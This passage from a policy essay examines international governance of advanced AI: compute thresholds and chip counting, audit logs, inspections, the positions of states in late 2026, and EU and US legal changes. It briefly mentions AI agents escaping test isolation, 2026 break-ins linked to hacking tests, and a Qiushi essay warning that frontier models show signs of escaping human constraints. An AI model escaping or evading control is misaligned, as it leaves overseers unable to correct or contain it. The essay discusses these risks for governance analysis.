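*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* gives a different reason to doubt restraint. It finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and suggests that the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. *A Draft of a Treaty*, which would ban superintelligence everywhere, cites the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent, but armies gave up little under that ban because they had plenty of other weapons.

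The same paper on advancing AI therefore reconsiders an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear energy in the 1940s. If only one body may build the most advanced models, inspectors need only find out whether anyone else is building one, which is easier than checking how dozens of companies build theirs. Countries would have to give up some sovereignty. The United States proposed such a monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

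### Counting chips and checking their use

Verification of AI development would probably start with chips, because the most advanced ones come from very few factories. Consider a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, a developer would need:

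10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling, these chips would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations needs a tenth as many chips and could fit into an ordinary data centre.

The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is fixed, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as training methods improve. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 29,000 chips to train would take about 3,200 of the same chips two years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the compute threshold and monitor a growing number of sites.

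Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, including the user, chip type, model and data. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish what share of its compute went into making models more capable. In their example, an agreement to slow AI development cuts that share from 66% to 20%.

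Dean and Larsen accept that basic logs would be too easy to falsify. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough for two runs of 10^26 operations every 100 days. Their method could show that a company had slowed its research overall, but it could not rule out a secret training run.

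Counting chips would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, because a hacking test uses far less computing power than training a frontier model. Enforcing an international standard on isolating test machines would require inspectors to examine networks.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

A country that admits foreign inspectors may expose its AI developers' trade secrets. Trager and colleagues report that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. The danger is greater in AI, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product.

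Some proposals would have national regulators inspect the companies and the international body inspect only the regulators, mainly so that model weights never have to leave the country. But the international body must then trust what the regulator reports, and a government that wants its developers to win has a motive to hide their faults. International inspection of the companies suits countries that distrust one another, but those countries are also the least likely to allow it.

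The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a compromise called managed access, in which a site may cover equipment or shut down computers if it shows inspectors in some other way that it is complying. An AI company could similarly show inspectors its chips, power use and network connections without giving them access to the model. Inspectors could then check how the company isolates its tests, but not what its models can do.

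Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take longer. A government could avoid the scheme by putting a project under military control, and the leading American developers already have defence contracts.

### The politics in December 2026

On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for AI companies to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories want the testing to be mandatory. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and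 India did not sign.

The statement leaves out what would happen to a country that refused, which is the hardest part of any enforcement scheme to design. The signatories have some means of applying pressure. One signatory, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, so the Dutch could hardly use them to put pressure on the United States.

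According to Uuk, Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the non-profits also support in their open letter to EU leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, once chaired by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators and reviews their work, but its decisions are not binding. In the letter, the non-profits also ask the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, which it could do without waiting for others.

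Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, to be created within a year. Guterres' term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it.

Britain will seek an international agreement on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker", according to a Politico report cited in Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). That offer may help to explain why Britain stayed out of the 21-country statement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would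 cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the compact would be another voluntary commitment unless members passed laws to carry it out.

#### The United States

The US government opposes a global regulator. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

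In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with American law and extending it abroad later. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

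The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make a global agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but only the president can negotiate a treaty.

#### China

China has endorsed multilateral oversight, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. But China risks little by supporting a global regulator while the United States blocks one, and it has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its own AI developers.

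China also has gaps at home. Many of its agencies have a stake in AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* notes that China already reviews models before release to control their content, and could easily adapt this system to safety. The legal power would transfer more easily than the expertise, because officials learn little about a chatbot's ability to hack by checking its political content.

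The United States and China planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026. The Center for American Progress wanted it to address loss of control but did not expect a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating. This approach would suit the problem of isolating AI agents during tests, since neither country gains if its own agents escape. However, each government could ignore what it learned.

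### What the EU would have to change

The EU would have to amend the AI Act to join a certification system, because the Act allows a model from any country onto the EU market if the developer complies. Aviation provides a precedent, since the Commission keeps a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU.

An import ban would fall under trade policy, which is the Union's responsibility alone. The Council could conclude an agreement that included one if the European Parliament consented. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so all 27 would probably have to ratify an agreement that also covered military AI.

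International inspectors would need new powers, because the AI Act does not expressly allow even the Commission to enter a developer's premises to inspect a model. If the international standard covered testing before release, the EU would also have to narrow the Act's exclusion for such testing.

The EU could not give an international body final authority to interpret the AI Act. In Opinion 2/13 (2014), the Court of Justice blocked the Union from joining the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the draft agreement threatened the Court's authority over EU law. An international body could set standards and report failures, but the EU courts would still decide whether a developer had broken the Act.

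### What the United States would have to change

Auditors in a certification system would first ask which federal authority can make a developer comply, and the United States lacks an adequate one. Congress could establish that authority through an ordinary statute, such as the SAFE AI Act, before anyone negotiated a treaty.

The US Senate sometimes reaches the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs. In 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer by 83 votes to 0, even though the protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. American chemical companies were already developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and an AI treaty would raise the same doubt.

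The president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by asking both chambers to approve an agreement by simple majority, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement. From 1946 to 1999, 94% of the international agreements the United States completed were not treaties in the constitutional sense, according to *Treaties Don't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A president can also sign some agreements alone, but such an agreement could not create new duties for AI developers without a statute, and the next president could abandon it.

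The trade measures would rely on different laws. The Commerce Department can already restrict chip exports under the 2018 export control statute. Blocking AI services from uncertified countries would be harder, because the emergency powers law that presidents usually use for such bans exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers fall in that category. Congress could pass a specific ban, as it did in 2024 for TikTok under Chinese ownership. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

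Congress could copy the inspection rules in its 1998 statute on chemical weapons. Under that statute, the government must obtain a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry, and the president may refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security. In an AI statute, the national security exception could keep inspectors out of almost any frontier developer.

Keeping the standard up to date would also be a problem. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not binding law in American courts. If an international body revised its AI standard every year, a federal agency would have to adopt each revision before enforcing it against a developer.
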